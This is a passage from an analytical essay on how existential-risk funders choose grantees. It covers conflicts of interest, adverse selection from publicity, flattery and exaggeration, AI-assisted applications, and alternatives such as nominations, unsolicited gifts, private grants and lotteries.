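Funders often ask evaluators with a conflict of interest to step aside. If Ruth is Marta's former boss and the only panel member who knows her, Ruth's stepping aside prevents a favour but leaves the decision to people who don't know Marta. In the example above, Marta's chance of a grant would fall from about 8 per cent to 1.3 per cent. A funder could instead ask Ruth to write down what she knows, and how she knows it, and let the rest of the panel decide. That keeps most of the information, though the others may find it hard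 to reject a colleague's friend.

The S-process makes it easier for someone with a conflict of interest to step aside, because several people control the money. If Ruth left Marta off her list in the earlier example, Omar would still give Marta $90,000. A small fund may have nobody else to decide. In 2025, ACX Grants turned down ideas it liked partly because of complicated conflicts. A fund in that position can refer the applicant to an outside donor. *A donor's biggest decision* describes grantmakers who did this.

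Some conflicts involve whole organisations. Habryka runs a new platform, Lightcone Commons, selects most of its evaluators and is one of them. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million of Tallinn's money for Lightcone's general support, and Tallinn then made the largest offer to Lightcone Commons. None of this shows that Habryka has favoured anyone, and funders can see almost all the evaluations before they commit any money. Still, a funder would be wise to compare Habryka's recommendations with those of evaluators who don't depend on Lightcone or its donors.

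### Full-time evaluators or people who do the work

The former manager thought that full-time staff, with more structure and support, would make the fund less insular. *A donor's biggest decision* also favours professionals. It urges donors to use "regrantors", meaning professionally run funds that pool many people's money, and compares amateurs who choose their own grants to hobbyists attempting heart surgery.

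Grantmakers get little feedback, unlike surgeons, who usually find out whether their patients recover. Ten years of full-time work could therefore make an evaluator faster without making her more accurate.

Parikh takes nearly the opposite view in the Long-Term Future Fund's closing announcement. The fund relied largely on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work they wanted to fund, such as research or running organisations. He thinks full-time grantmakers have too little contact with that work, and that few understand any one area deeply enough to back a promising idea that others look down on. They can also be slow to change their minds, because they have commitments to past grantees and have to ask others for news that a researcher would hear at work.

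Timaeus's history gives his view some support, since Manifund's part-time regrantors backed the group long before Coefficient Giving's full-time staff made their much larger grant. But the two decisions aren't really comparable, because it is much easier to risk $143,000 on a new group than $160 million. Many other groups that part-time regrantors backed in 2023 will never receive anything like the larger amount.

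People who do the work also have more conflicts of interest, because the applicants are their colleagues and competitors. Even if a working researcher is better than a full-time evaluator at judging people she knows, she may be worse at judging strangers, because she doesn't have time to call their former supervisors.

A fund can divide the work of assessing applicants among people with different levels of experience. At SoGive, a charity research organisation, junior staff attended calls with applicants and wrote up notes, more experienced staff reviewed applications, and experts mainly advised at key moments. SoGive gave every applicant feedback. Senior staff rarely disagreed when junior staff wanted to reject someone, which SoGive took as a sign that the arrangement worked, though it may only mean that senior staff trusted the juniors' notes. Parikh doubted that the method would scale,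 since SoGive had about 26 applicants and $300,000 to give, while his fund had around 1,000 applications a year.

The cost doesn't look prohibitive. Spending five hours on each of the 878 applications the Long-Term Future Fund received in the year to March 2023 would take 4,390 hours, or a little over two full-time staff for a year. At $75 an hour, that would cost about $330,000, or 3.6 per cent of the $9.1 million the fund gave away. Another reader of Bergal's reflections suggested training junior evaluators to spot possible harms, so that they could approve low-risk grants alone and send riskier ones to a senior colleague.

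Parikh concedes that grantmaking at the Centre for Effective Altruism benefits greatly from dedicated staff, especially for the small grants his fund specialised in. This applies to most stipends, so staff with time to call referees and interview strangers are probably the better choice for an ordinary application like Marta's. Parikh's argument is stronger when the decision depends on whether a strange research idea could work, because an evaluator cannot learn this from references if neither she nor the referees understand the research.

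## How visible donors change what applicants do

Marta can learn about her evaluators by reading a fund's website, looking up its past grants and asking friends what its evaluators like. Donor visibility covers four facts she may learn: that the money exists, who gives it, how much there is and what the donor likes to fund. Learning each fact tends to change a different part of applicants' behaviour.

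| What applicants know | What it tends to change | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The money exists | How many people apply, and how good they are | Application counts, and some measurements from science funding |
| Who gives it | How people treat the donor | Testimony, mostly from funders |
| How much there is | How hard people compete | A mathematical model, and a few measurements from science funding |
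| What the donor likes | What applicants say and what they work on | Testimony about what they say, and measurements from science funding about what they work on |

A donor can reveal some of these facts and hide others. For example, two donors on Habryka's provisional list for Lightcone Commons disclosed roughly how much they would give but not their names.

### Who applies once the money is public

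Suppose a donor has told only a few colleagues about his stipends. Fifty people apply, 20 of them strong. He then announces the programme publicly, and 500 people apply, 60 of them strong. The announcement has tripled the number of strong applicants but cut their share from 40 per cent to 12 per cent. This is adverse selection, in which an offer worsens the applicant pool by attracting disproportionately many weaker candidates.

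Publicising stipends could easily attract weaker applicants. Strong people are more likely to have heard about the money already and to have a good job they don't want to leave. For someone with poor prospects, even a 5 per cent chance of $60,000 is worth $3,000, which is good pay for an afternoon filling in a form.

The donor's screening method passes 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones. In the last row of the table, weak applicants have learned to imitate strong ones, so 40 per cent of the weak applicants pass.

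| | Strong applicants who pass | Everyone who passes | Share who are strong | Cost per strong person at $60,000 a stipend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | 16 | 22 | 73% | $82,500 |
| After the announcement | 48 | 136 | 35% | $170,000 |
| After the announcement, with imitation | 48 | 224 | 21% | $280,000 |

Whether the announcement was a good idea depends on the donor's budget. If he can still afford only 22 stipends and picks at random from those who pass, he will fund about eight strong people instead of 16, or five if weak applicants have learned to imitate strong ones.

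A second check can undo much of the damage. If it is as accurate as the first and makes independent mistakes, it leaves 56 people, of whom 38 are strong. The cost per strong person falls to $87,500, nearly what it was before the announcement, and the donor has more than twice as many strong people to fund. But if imitators can also pass the second check 40 per cent of the time, the cost falls only to $170,000. More reviewing works well against a large number of weak applications, as long as reviewers can still recognise them as weak.

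More applications also leave the donor less time to read each one. If he had 100 hours, he could spend two hours on each of 50 applications, but only 12 minutes on each of 500.

Nobody seems to have measured adverse selection among applicants for existential-risk money. The Long-Term Future Fund received about four times as many applications in the year to March 2023 as it had in 2020, and it accepted 30 per cent of them, up from 16 per cent. This suggests that either the new applicants weren't much worse or the fund lowered its standards, but these figures can't show which.

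In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) recalls that when FTX money was pouring into effective altruism, the bar for funding dropped and the community's norms seemed to decay. He was close to leaving the movement at the time. This is a personal reflection, and he isn't sure how well calibrated it is.

Evidence from science funding suggests that a public offer can also attract better people. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) found that more productive scientists pursued NIH grants for research on topics the agency had chosen. But those calls asked established scientists for a full proposal on a narrow subject. A stipend that anyone can apply for by filling in a form does much less to deter weak candidates.

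### How people treat a known donor

James Özden ran nonprofits before he became a grantmaker for groups that help people and animals. In *What I didn't expect about being a funder*, he writes that people he hadn't heard from started wanting to "catch up" or get his feedback on their work, almost from one month to the next. They listened more closely, agreed with him more often and laughed at jokes he doesn't think are good. He doesn't blame them, because he used to treat funders the same way.

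Özden became more suspicious than he would like. When someone he barely knows asks for advice on a subject he knows little about, he assumes they want money. He sometimes wonders about the motives of old acquaintances too, though they may only want to see him. Before a large global health conference, people advised one of his readers to memorise photographs of important funders so that he could find them in a crowded room.

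Flattery also affects grants, because a donor who hears little disagreement may become too confident in his own judgement, and people may stop telling him what is going wrong. Özden says he always seems to hear bad news about an organisation from other funders, friends or rival groups instead of from the organisation itself. If Marta's method fails in March, the funder who decides whether to renew her stipend may be the last person in the field to know.

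This is one person's account from outside existential-risk funding, so it can't show how common such behaviour is. Still, Özden could compare how the same people treated him before and after he had money to give, which most donors can't do because they have been rich for as long as applicants have known them.

### The expected Anthropic donations

In 2025 and 2026, many people in effective altruism began preparing for donors who hadn't yet given most of their money. Employees of the AI company Anthropic own shares that could make them very rich, and some have said they will give much of that wealth away. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* stresses that nobody can count on the money, since the company's valuation could collapse or the employees could spend the money on themselves. Even so, one donor had already changed his plans, reasoning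 that if a lot of money will reach his favourite charities next year, his own donations do more good now.

ElliotTep (2026), in *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems*, worries about what happens when every charity approaches these employees directly. A single charity gains by doing so, because it may get a donation that would otherwise go elsewhere. But if they all do it, they all have to hire fundraisers and none has an advantage.

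Suppose 200 charities each give a half-hour pitch to each of 50 donors. That makes 10,000 pitches, and each donor spends 100 hours listening. If each charity instead applied to three funds, and ten funds each pitched to the 50 donors, there would be 600 applications and 500 pitches, and each donor would spend five hours listening. According to ElliotTep, most of the Anthropic employees he has talked to want a fund manager they trust, and some have found direct pitches stressful.

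He also describes disguised pitches. Someone asks to meet for advice on a project, then mentions in the meeting that it needs funding. A group whose real aim is to reduce the suffering of chickens tells a donor who cares about climate change that its plan is a climate project. He says this is fairly common among people who deal with major donors. A donor who finds out will probably give less the next year and may also distrust honest groups, which then bear much of the harm.

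ElliotTep works for Senterra Funders, which recommends animal welfare funds to Anthropic donors, so his employer would benefit if charities stopped approaching those donors directly. He disclosed this. One reader thought it looked like a lobbyist asking competitors to stay away, and pointed out that thousands of funds could pester Anthropic employees just as charities do. ElliotTep agreed that his advice suits his job but said he gives it because he believes it. There are far fewer funds than charities, which supports his point about wasted time but doesn't show that donors should follow the funds that happen to reach them.

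Rowe replied that sending the money through a few funds would reduce grift but also narrow the range of projects people try. He thinks the existing funds share too many views and that the AI funds seem to coordinate heavily. He also thinks a few dozen people would end up with most of the power. Despite his memories of the FTX period, he praised the FTX Future Fund's regrantors for letting more people make risky bets. Another funder, who had nearly received one of those grants, also wanted more regrantors but guessed that the programme had wasted a lot of money.

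Suppose an unusual but excellent project has a 10 per cent chance of appealing to any one donor. Among 50 donors who decide independently, it will almost certainly find a backer. If all 50 follow five funds that think alike, its chance is only 10 per cent. As with regrantors, having many independent donors also helps harmful projects find funding, so Rowe's argument is strongest where the worst likely result is wasted money.

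Several people in the discussion favoured funding circles, groups of donors who look at proposals together but make their own decisions. Donors in a circle avoid most pitches without handing their money to a fund. They still have to spend time on the circle, and many already work very long hours.

### What people spend to win

Knowing how much money is available helps Marta decide whether to apply and how hard to work on her application. Applying takes time away from her research. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* describes a "Scientist's Dilemma" in which each scientist can improve her chances by submitting more proposals, but if everyone does so, they all lose research time and the total funding stays the same. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the success rate fell from 27 per cent in 2002 to between 20 and 22 per cent in 2004–2008 as the number of proposals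 grew.

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, use the economic theory of contests to work out how much research could be lost to competition for funding. In their model, each researcher knows the value of her idea, *v*, but the funder sees only her proposal. A stronger proposal is more likely to win but takes more time away from research. The funder can learn something about an idea from its proposal because good ideas are easier to write up well than poor ones. Writing also sharpens a researcher's thinking, which makes up for part of the lost time.

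Suppose reviewers always rank proposals correctly. The funder can fund a certain share of the researchers, and the worst idea that wins has value *v\**. The researcher with that idea would give up research worth as much as *v\** to get the grant, and competition from people just below her forces her to give up that much. Everyone with a better idea must write an equally strong proposal, but they give up somewhat less research to do it.

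If there are many grants, *v\** is low and people with excellent ideas can win with fairly little effort. If there is only one, the best losing idea is nearly as good as the winner's, so she has to put in effort worth almost as much as her research to beat it, and the grant does science almost no good.

In Gross and Bergstrom's main example, ideas range in value from 0.25 to 1, good ideas are rarer than poor ones, and researchers get back a third of the effort they put into writing a proposal. With perfect reviewers, a winner whose idea has value *v* loses research worth *v\**²/*v*. The table shows the average loss as a share of the value of the funded research. The last column adds a private reward for winning, such as prestige or promotion, worth 0.25.

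| Share of researchers the funder can pay for | Value lost to writing proposals | Value lost if winning also brings a private reward |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 58% | 87% |
| 15% | 78% | 105% |
| 1% | 95% | 120% |

A loss above 100 per cent means the competition prevents more research than it funds, and the funder would do better to hand out the money at random. The private reward makes people work harder on their proposals without changing which ideas win.

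These percentages illustrate the model and aren't estimates for any real funder, since Gross and Bergstrom chose the values without using data. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste, because an applicant gains less from polishing a proposal if the reviewers may not notice. The more general result is that a competition must eventually become less efficient as the number of grants approaches one.

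A donor who attracts more publicity therefore has to provide more money too. The donor with 22 stipends could fund 44 per cent of applicants before his announcement and 4.4 per cent afterwards. Under the model, strong applicants would then have to spend much more time proving that they were strong. A lottery among the good applications would reduce that pressure, but the funded ideas would be somewhat weaker on average.

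Shortening the application form may not save applicants much work. In 2014, Australia's main medical research funder halved the length of one of its forms, and researchers spent more time on it. Two NSF divisions tried replacing two competitions a year with a single two-stage one, partly to save applicants work, but didn't save them much. Gross and Bergstrom cite both cases, which they call anecdotes, to support their prediction that applicants' effort depends on the prize and the number of winners.

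Myers (2022) found that professors who spend more time fundraising don't spend significantly less time on research, even after he adjusted for other differences between them. They seem to take at least some of the fundraising time from elsewhere, perhaps from teaching, administration or sleep. Or they may work long hours at everything, in which case they would do more research if they had no proposals to write.

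Existential-risk funders probably waste much less of their applicants' time than the table suggests. ACX Grants received about 16 applications per grant in 2025. If each took five hours, applicants spent nearly 80 hours per grant, or two weeks of work, which is small compared with a year's stipend. The model also fits long-running competitions best, because their applicants have had time to learn what wins, and many programmes in this field are new. But winning may bring large private rewards. If a first grant attracts later funding mainly because it works as an endorsement, as may have happened with the Dutch early-career grants, Marta has good reason to spend far longer on her application than the research alone would justify.

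### Telling donors what they want to hear

Tailoring means changing what one says or works on to match a donor's preferences. Existential-risk funders openly state that they want to reduce existential risk, and they ask applicants on their forms how they would do it.

Elizabeth (2023), in *Grant applications and grand narratives*, describes how being asked about her project's impact on the world affected her when she applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. She usually wanted money for something narrow, such as testing vegans in effective altruism for nutritional problems. She thought this was a good project, but the question made it look "small and sad". She felt an urge to make things up and claim more certainty than she had, and then to give up on the application.

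Her plans began to change as well as her words. While applying for money to review research on stimulants, she found herself adding a method that would let individuals test medicines on themselves. She didn't want to develop it, so she removed it before submitting. She blamed the addition mostly on questions about how a project might expand with more money. A less careful applicant might have won the larger grant and spent a year on work they didn't want to do.

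Elizabeth thinks the people most comfortable with such questions are those who don't mind lying. The questions may also put off people who would do useful work for other reasons. A friend of hers organised a community because they enjoyed it, and struggled to justify the work in terms of existential risk even though others thought it would help. Elizabeth once wrote only that a project would improve people's reasoning, and got the money. She felt able to leave it at that because she knew roughly how the judges thought, and because Lightspeed had promised to ask follow-up questions. An applicant unfamiliar with the judges' thinking wouldn't have known that a short answer was enough.

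Stuart Buck, a former grantmaker at the $2 billion philanthropy Arnold Ventures, agreed with her. Caleb Parikh, who had worked on the Long-Term Future Fund's form, mostly didn't. He thought applicants took the question to mean "what are the expected consequences of your project?" The answers he read didn't usually sound like grand narratives, and nobody had complained to the fund about the question before. He admitted that it might be putting people off but thought this unlikely. His evidence on that point is weak, because people who give up on a form don't submit answers. It is better evidence about those who do apply, though skilled exaggerators would try to hide their exaggeration.

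Seth Herd, whose career has been funded mostly by US government grants, defended asking applicants how their projects would have an impact. The government doesn't ask him for a careful argument about this, and he thinks people therefore compete on how well they know the agency and its likely reviewers. In his experience, effective altruist funders do much better because they do ask. He suggested telling applicants that they don't need a grand narrative, since the funder might see one they had missed.

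Exaggeration is hard to stop because funders expect it. Özden says he cuts most groups' goals by at least half before considering how valuable they are. Suppose Marta honestly expects four cities to adopt her method, while a rival with the same expectation claims eight. If Özden halves both figures, Marta appears to offer two cities and her rival four. Unless he can tell which of them exaggerated, Marta has to exaggerate as well to get a fair hearing.

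He attributes the overestimates largely to honest optimism about plans, so not all of this is tailoring. He also says he trusts groups more when they tell him bad news, which gives Marta some reason to be frank. But that reward depends on a long relationship, so it matters less to someone who fills in a form once and gets a yes or no.

Applicants have the most room to exaggerate when they claim a small chance of an enormous success, as claims about reducing existential risk usually do. Özden often sees proposals that put such a chance at 1 per cent or 10 per cent, as if those figures were cautious. He thinks the real chance of success in a project such as changing a national law may be nearer 0.1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. An applicant who says 1 per cent when the truth is 0.01 per cent overstates her project's value a hundredfold, and nobody could prove her wrong if it failed, because failure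 was very likely at either probability.

Elizabeth suggests asking applicants for their 5th, 50th and 99th percentile outcomes. Marta could then write that she will probably produce one decent paper, with a 1 per cent chance of a method that cities everywhere adopt. The funder would see both the dream and a prediction it could later check. Elizabeth also suggests letting applicants name someone the funder respects who can explain why the work matters. This would have helped her friend, but not an outsider who knows no one like that.

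### Changing the work itself

A donor's preferences may also change what people study. The best measurements come from science funding. Myers studied calls in which the NIH typically set aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years, according to his summary, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019).

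Most scientists didn't change their research much to get funding. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were much more likely to apply if the call closely matched their earlier work. Being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The amount of money on offer also mattered, but much less.

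Myers estimated from these choices that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million, more than the NIH pays under any of its common grants, to change her research by 30 per cent. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a fairly small change would require an extra $1 million a year, or four times the usual funds.

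If changing the work is that hard and redescribing it is easy, a donor who announces a favourite topic will mostly get new descriptions of old work. A professor who studies wastewater chemistry can add a paragraph about engineered viruses in an hour. The donor should therefore look at what the professor plans to do differently from last year.

Someone like Marta would probably change fields for much less money. Myers's scientists had laboratories, specialised staff and years of training in one subject, while a newcomer may have no research programme to abandon. If the only stipends on offer are for AI safety, she may switch from sewage for $60,000. That is good if the donor is right about which problem matters more. But he may take the rush of applicants as confirmation that he is right, when they are only responding to the priorities on his website.

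Donors' preferences could also affect what people say in public. In *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum discussion from December 2025, one participant imagined people keeping quiet about their support for pausing AI development to avoid annoying donors whose wealth comes from AI. Grantmakers might likewise avoid recommending such work to their other clients. This worry is speculative, and such silence would be hard to detect.

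Donors' tastes can still decide which organisations grow, even if everyone speaks freely and nobody applies pressure. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that Anthropic employees will probably fund safety research and governance work that the company can live with, and give little to groups such as PauseAI that want it to stop. This depends on thousands of employees having similar tastes, which they may not. If they do, a donor who disagrees with them could do an unusual amount of good by funding what they leave out.

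### Applications written with AI

AI systems reduce the work of applying and of tailoring an application. In a policy notice, NIH (2025) reported evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round. Since September 25, 2025, it has accepted no more than six applications a year from each investigator. It also no longer considers applications substantially developed by AI to be the applicant's original ideas. If it detects such AI use after making a grant, it can refer the case to research misconduct investigators or end the funding.

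NIH didn't report how many people had flooded it with applications this way, but noted that relatively few applicants averaged more than six a year. The cap is also easier to enforce than the authorship rule, because it's easier to count applications than to decide who developed an idea.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, measured how AI use relates to what scientists propose. They used confidential NIH and NSF proposals from two large American universities, including rejected ones, and the public summaries of all grants from the two agencies. They estimated how much of each summary AI had altered by comparing its vocabulary with that of summaries from 2021 and of AI-rewritten versions of those summaries. Signs of AI use rose sharply from 2023. Scientists fell into two groups, one that barely used AI and one in which it had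 altered roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the text.

When the same investigator used more AI, the proposal tended to be more like work the agency had recently funded. Moving from low to high use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about five percentile points among NSF grants and four among NIH grants. When Qian and colleagues had AI rewrite the 2021 summaries, their measure of distinctiveness barely changed, which suggests that the ideas themselves had become more alike, not just the wording.

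Higher AI use was also associated with a success rate about four percentage points higher at the NIH, but with no clear difference at the NSF. NIH grants with more AI use produced about 5 per cent more papers in their first year or two, without a clear increase in highly cited ones. None of this shows that AI caused the differences. Investigators may use more AI when proposing routine follow-ups to earlier grants, which would resemble funded work and might succeed more often anyway.

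Existential-risk funders have published nothing comparable, but they have reason to expect applications to drift towards past grants in the same way. A fund that explains its decisions in public also gives applicants material for an AI system to copy. Secrecy, however, would favour insiders, who would still know what the judges like. AI can also help a good researcher who writes poor English or has never seen a successful application.

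In the pool example, AI could raise the pass rate of weak applicants from 20 to 40 per cent. Even if it also raised the pass rate of strong applicants from 80 to 90 per cent, only 23 per cent of those who passed would be strong. Making proposals easier to write also might not save anyone time. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, if every proposal takes half as much effort to write, applicants write stronger proposals until they are putting in as much effort as before.

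The donor could add a check that AI can't easily help with, such as a live conversation in which Marta has to defend her plan. Half an hour with each of the 224 people who passed in the imitation example would take 112 hours and cost $8,400 at $75 an hour. If the conversation passed 80 per cent of strong applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones, the cost per strong person would fall from $280,000 to about $115,000. An informal chat probably wouldn't be that accurate, but it could be much less accurate and still be worth the money.

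## Open calls, nominations, unsolicited gifts and private grants

A donor worried about flattery and exaggeration could keep his money secret, but then he could fund only the people he happened to hear about. Donors have tried several compromises between advertising to everyone and telling nobody, and each tends to miss different people.

### Open calls

In 2020 the Long-Term Future Fund took applications in three rounds a year and gave away about $450,000 in each. Someone who thought of a project the day after a deadline had to wait about four months for the next one. If ideas came up evenly through the year, the average wait before review began was two months.

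Asya Bergal, who became the fund's chair in February 2021, pushed it to accept applications at any time. When EA Funds announced the change in *You can now apply to EA Funds anytime*, it said it would consider grants from $1,000 to $500,000, and sometimes more.

In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal credited the switch with grants that other funders would have missed because those funders had deadlines or supported a narrower range of work. That is plausible, but she couldn't see all the applications other funders received. A fund could test the claim by asking applicants where else they had applied and checking a year later whether those it rejected had found money elsewhere.

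An open call also brings in ideas that the donor hasn't thought of. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of the Transformative AI Fund's best grants to go to projects its staff wouldn't have known to ask for. Bergal learned from reading applications what people wanted to work on, which helped in her other job at Open Philanthropy.

Rolling applications are harder to compare. In a round, managers could read 50 or more applications together and pick the best. With rolling applications, they judge each one against their own sense of what is good enough, which can shift. Someone who applied to the fund just after FTX collapsed probably had to meet a higher standard than someone with an equally good plan a few months earlier.

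Open calls miss people who never hear of them or can't bring themselves to apply, and they can exclude others for reasons unrelated to ability. The Transformative AI Fund currently supports work on biological risks only where it overlaps with AI. In *Lightcone Commons*, Oliver Habryka warns applicants in India and Russia that the platform probably can't pay them, because he has found it nearly impossible to send grants there. A reader in India suggested that the platform buy research from people there as a service instead, and Habryka said he would look into it.

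Applicants can game an open call by writing well. By 2023 Bergal was pushing her overstretched managers to prioritise applications that looked especially promising at a glance. That was reasonable when some applicants had urgent deadlines, but it favours anyone who can write an impressive first paragraph. Lightcone Commons gives each application a score from Pangram, software that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. The score may help catch some applicants who carelessly pass off AI writing as their own, but it could also count against an able researcher who used AI to correct her English.

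### Secret nomination

Nobody can apply for a MacArthur Fellowship, often called a "genius grant". Each year the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, typically chooses 20 to 30 people from any field and gives each of them $800,000 over five years. Recipients can spend the money however they like and don't have to report on it. The idea came partly from a 1976 article by George Burch, a doctor who wanted funders to spare researchers the distraction of applications and review committees.

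According to the MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows*, staff invite nominators who know many creative people in their fields to serve for several months. A nominator writes a statement about a candidate and suggests others who could assess her. Staff then collect letters from experts and samples of her work. A committee of about 12 people discusses the file and may set it aside for another year or recommend her to the foundation's board. The process takes at least nine months and sometimes several years.

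The foundation keeps everyone involved anonymous and asks them not to tell the candidate. Lewis (2014), in *Leader of "Genius Grant" Program Spreads the Word to Inspire Creativity*, describes the programme's director phoning 21 strangers with the surprise news that each would receive $625,000, the size of the award at the time.

Nomination saves candidates a lot of work. The foundation receives about 2,000 nominations a year. If each nominee spent 20 hours applying, the applications would take 40,000 hours in total, or 1,600 hours for each of 25 awards. Candidates also don't write a proposal, so they can't tailor one to the foundation.

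People hoping for a MacArthur fellowship could still try to influence a nominator. The MacArthur Foundation says anonymity protects participants from a flood of unsolicited requests, which suggests it expects people to lobby them if they can. Nobody seems to have documented anyone lobbying a suspected nominator, though such conversations would rarely become public. Secrecy isn't perfect either. The foundation says nominees occasionally find out they have been nominated, and its programme director told ABC News, for *This year's MacArthur 'genius' fellows include more writers, artists and storytellers*, that "most" nominators understand the value of secrecy.

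Keeping nominators' identities secret works much better in a large field. If ten of a field's 500 prominent people are nominators, someone who approaches one at random has a 2 per cent chance of reaching a nominator, compared with 25 per cent if the field has only 40 prominent people. Existential-risk research is closer to the smaller field, and an ambitious researcher there might flatter everyone prominent.

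Nominators can only suggest people they know of. The MacArthur Foundation's *MacArthur Fellows Program* (2024), a review by outside consultants, found that people who did not agree to nominate anyone mostly said they were busy or couldn't think of anyone who met the criteria.

The second reason may partly reflect the criteria, which require a record of significant accomplishment. An invited nominator might know a brilliant 24-year-old but correctly conclude that she doesn't qualify yet.

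Critics think MacArthur awards mostly go to people who are already successful. *MacArthur Fellowships* (2013) reports that 15 of that year's 24 fellows had tenure at elite institutions, and proposes excluding people with such tenure. *A Word About Those Genius Grants and "Lotto Philanthropy"* finds that nine of the 21 fellows in 2014 had some connection to an Ivy League university. These counts don't prove favouritism, because such universities hire many creative people. To show bias, critics would need to compare the fellows with equally creative people whom nobody nominated, and no list of such people exists.

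Crooked Timber's *Alternative MacArthurs* (2015) argues that the MacArthur Foundation is unlikely to choose someone truly unknown, even if it can find them, because the award's prestige depends partly on elite networks approving of the winners. A private donor with no prestige to protect could ask nominators for people who have published nothing, and could look for nominators outside the usual circles, such as the managers of city laboratories.

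The secrecy also ends when someone wins, because winners are named publicly. Most fellows in the review reported little or no harm, but several had faced jealousy serious enough to disrupt their lives, and a few had trouble getting money from other funders. A donor who wants to help people who dislike attention could keep the winners' names private too.

Lightcone Commons combines an open call with something like nomination, because its evaluators can recommend people who haven't applied. But evaluators earn the same 2 per cent fee whether they search for someone new or choose from existing applications, so they have little financial reason to search.

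### Unsolicited gifts

In 2018 someone asked on Facebook where to donate. Two people recommended a donor lottery, which pools donors' money and lets one donor, drawn at random, decide where it all goes. If ten people put in $10,000 each, only the winner has to spend time working out how to give away $100,000. Ben Hoffman liked that idea, but also suggested giving money without restrictions to individuals who had done good work, or asking them where to give it.

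In the exchange that Bensinger published, he wrote that another "decent option" was to give unsolicited gifts to friends or acquaintances who seem benevolent and competent, have a good use for the money and aren't asking for any.

Hoffman thought that asking for suggestions in public favours charities that are "memetically fit", meaning that people readily pass on their names. A charity may be memetically fit because it does excellent work, or because it has a simple story and enthusiastic supporters. Marta's sewage research would do badly on Facebook however good it is, since few people have heard of it and it takes several minutes to explain. Hoffman declined to name any charities in the thread but offered to suggest some privately.

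One donor offered gifts of several thousand dollars to friends who were struggling financially while doing important work. Some refused. The donor says that a strong majority of those who accepted later won large grants or contracts from respected organisations, usually after years of making their projects easier for outsiders to understand. This is encouraging, but it is the donor's own account of friends picked for their promise, some of whom might have done as well without the money.

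One reader of Hoffman's advice objected that nearly anyone he knew personally was already among the richest people in the world, so the money would probably do more for a poor family abroad. Bensinger, who had posted the advice for discussion and not as an endorsement, replied that the aim is to free friends to start projects that would help many other people, not to make the friends better off. This answers the objection only if the friend is likely to start such a project.

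Another reader worried that these gifts would concentrate money among people who already know one another, and doubted that she knew the people who could do the most good with it. Bensinger replied that large donors can't easily assess such small needs, or show onlookers that meeting them is justified. This explains why a friend's need might go unmet, but doesn't address the worry about people without well-off friends. If Marta knows 150 people and one person in 1,000 makes gifts like these, the chance that she knows at least one such donor is 14 per cent. If her acquaintances are well-paid programmers, and one in 100 of them makes such gifts, the chance is 78 per cent.

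Favouritism is hard to avoid because people tend to think well of their friends. Bensinger suggested that donors ask someone else to check their reasoning, skip cases where they distrust their own motives, or let someone they trust choose. The check would help most if the checker didn't know the friend, though she would then know less about the friend's work.

Money can also strain a friendship or make the recipient dependent. The donor who gave to friends avoided loans, told nobody else about the gifts and made clear that each was a one-off. None of the friends asked for more. When one later offered to repay the money, the donor told them to give it to someone else.

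Unsolicited gifts are hard to game as long as nobody expects them. If people learned that a rich programmer gives money to talented people who don't ask for help, some of his acquaintances might start mentioning their unpaid rent, without asking for help, in the hope of receiving a gift.

### Private grants

A fund can advertise its grants widely and still let recipients stay anonymous, an option EA Funds announced in *Public reports are now optional for EA Funds grantees*. Refusing a public report would very rarely affect an individual's chances of funding, though it might slightly reduce an established organisation's. If fund managers were uncomfortable making a grant privately, they could offer to pass the application to private donors.

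Several people had told the managers they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Someone seeking money for mental health support, for example, might not want future employers to know. Detailed reports could also embarrass people whose work the fund supported. Habryka had recommended Alex Turner's grant, but anyone could read that he doubted the research would make much progress.

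Bergal supported optional reporting and stopped requiring managers to write detailed reports, so that they could spend more time on applications. She accepted that the public would learn less, but thought making more good grants mattered more. The Long-Term Future Fund left 11 per cent of its money unreported, which would be about $1 million of the $9.1 million it awarded in the year to March 2023.

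Some donors objected strongly, especially after FTX collapsed. One said the managers could be giving money to charities run by their friends and nobody would know. A manager replied that anyone uncomfortable trusting the managers' judgement probably shouldn't donate to the fund. Another reader noted that Giving What We Can was recommending these funds to "most people", who had no way to assess the managers. EA Funds' head at the time said its trustees oversaw large grants. That protects against some abuses, but donors still can't see what they paid for.

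Another donor asked for an option to fund only public grants. The head of EA Funds thought this would change nothing, because managers would use other people's donations for the private grants. With $1 million of private grants in a $9.1 million budget, he would be right unless donors restricted more than $8.1 million, or 89 per cent of the total, to public grants. The option would still have shown the managers how many donors objected to private ones.

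A better compromise is to publish totals without names. One reader suggested reporting, for example, that the fund had spent $100,000 on individuals' mental health in the last quarter. The Transformative AI Fund similarly plans to leave private grants out of its database but include them in the totals it publishes for each cause and grant size. Totals can still reveal who received a grant if a category contains only one private grant, so a small fund may have to combine several categories or quarters.

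Private grants also make it harder for later applicants to learn what a fund will pay for. A person who needs money for therapy may not apply if she can't see that the fund has ever paid for it, while someone whose friend received such a grant will know to ask.

Some funds tell only their donors what they support. According to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview Philanthropy sends reports on its private funds directly to donors so it can back confidential or unusually risky projects. Longview's *Frontier AI Fund* offers its first report to potential donors looking to give more than $100,000. These donors can check where the money went, but applicants and independent reviewers can't learn from the reports.

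### Drawing lots

Science funders outside the United States already use partial lotteries like the one recommended for the NIH. Some fund the best applications outright and draw lots only among those near the threshold.

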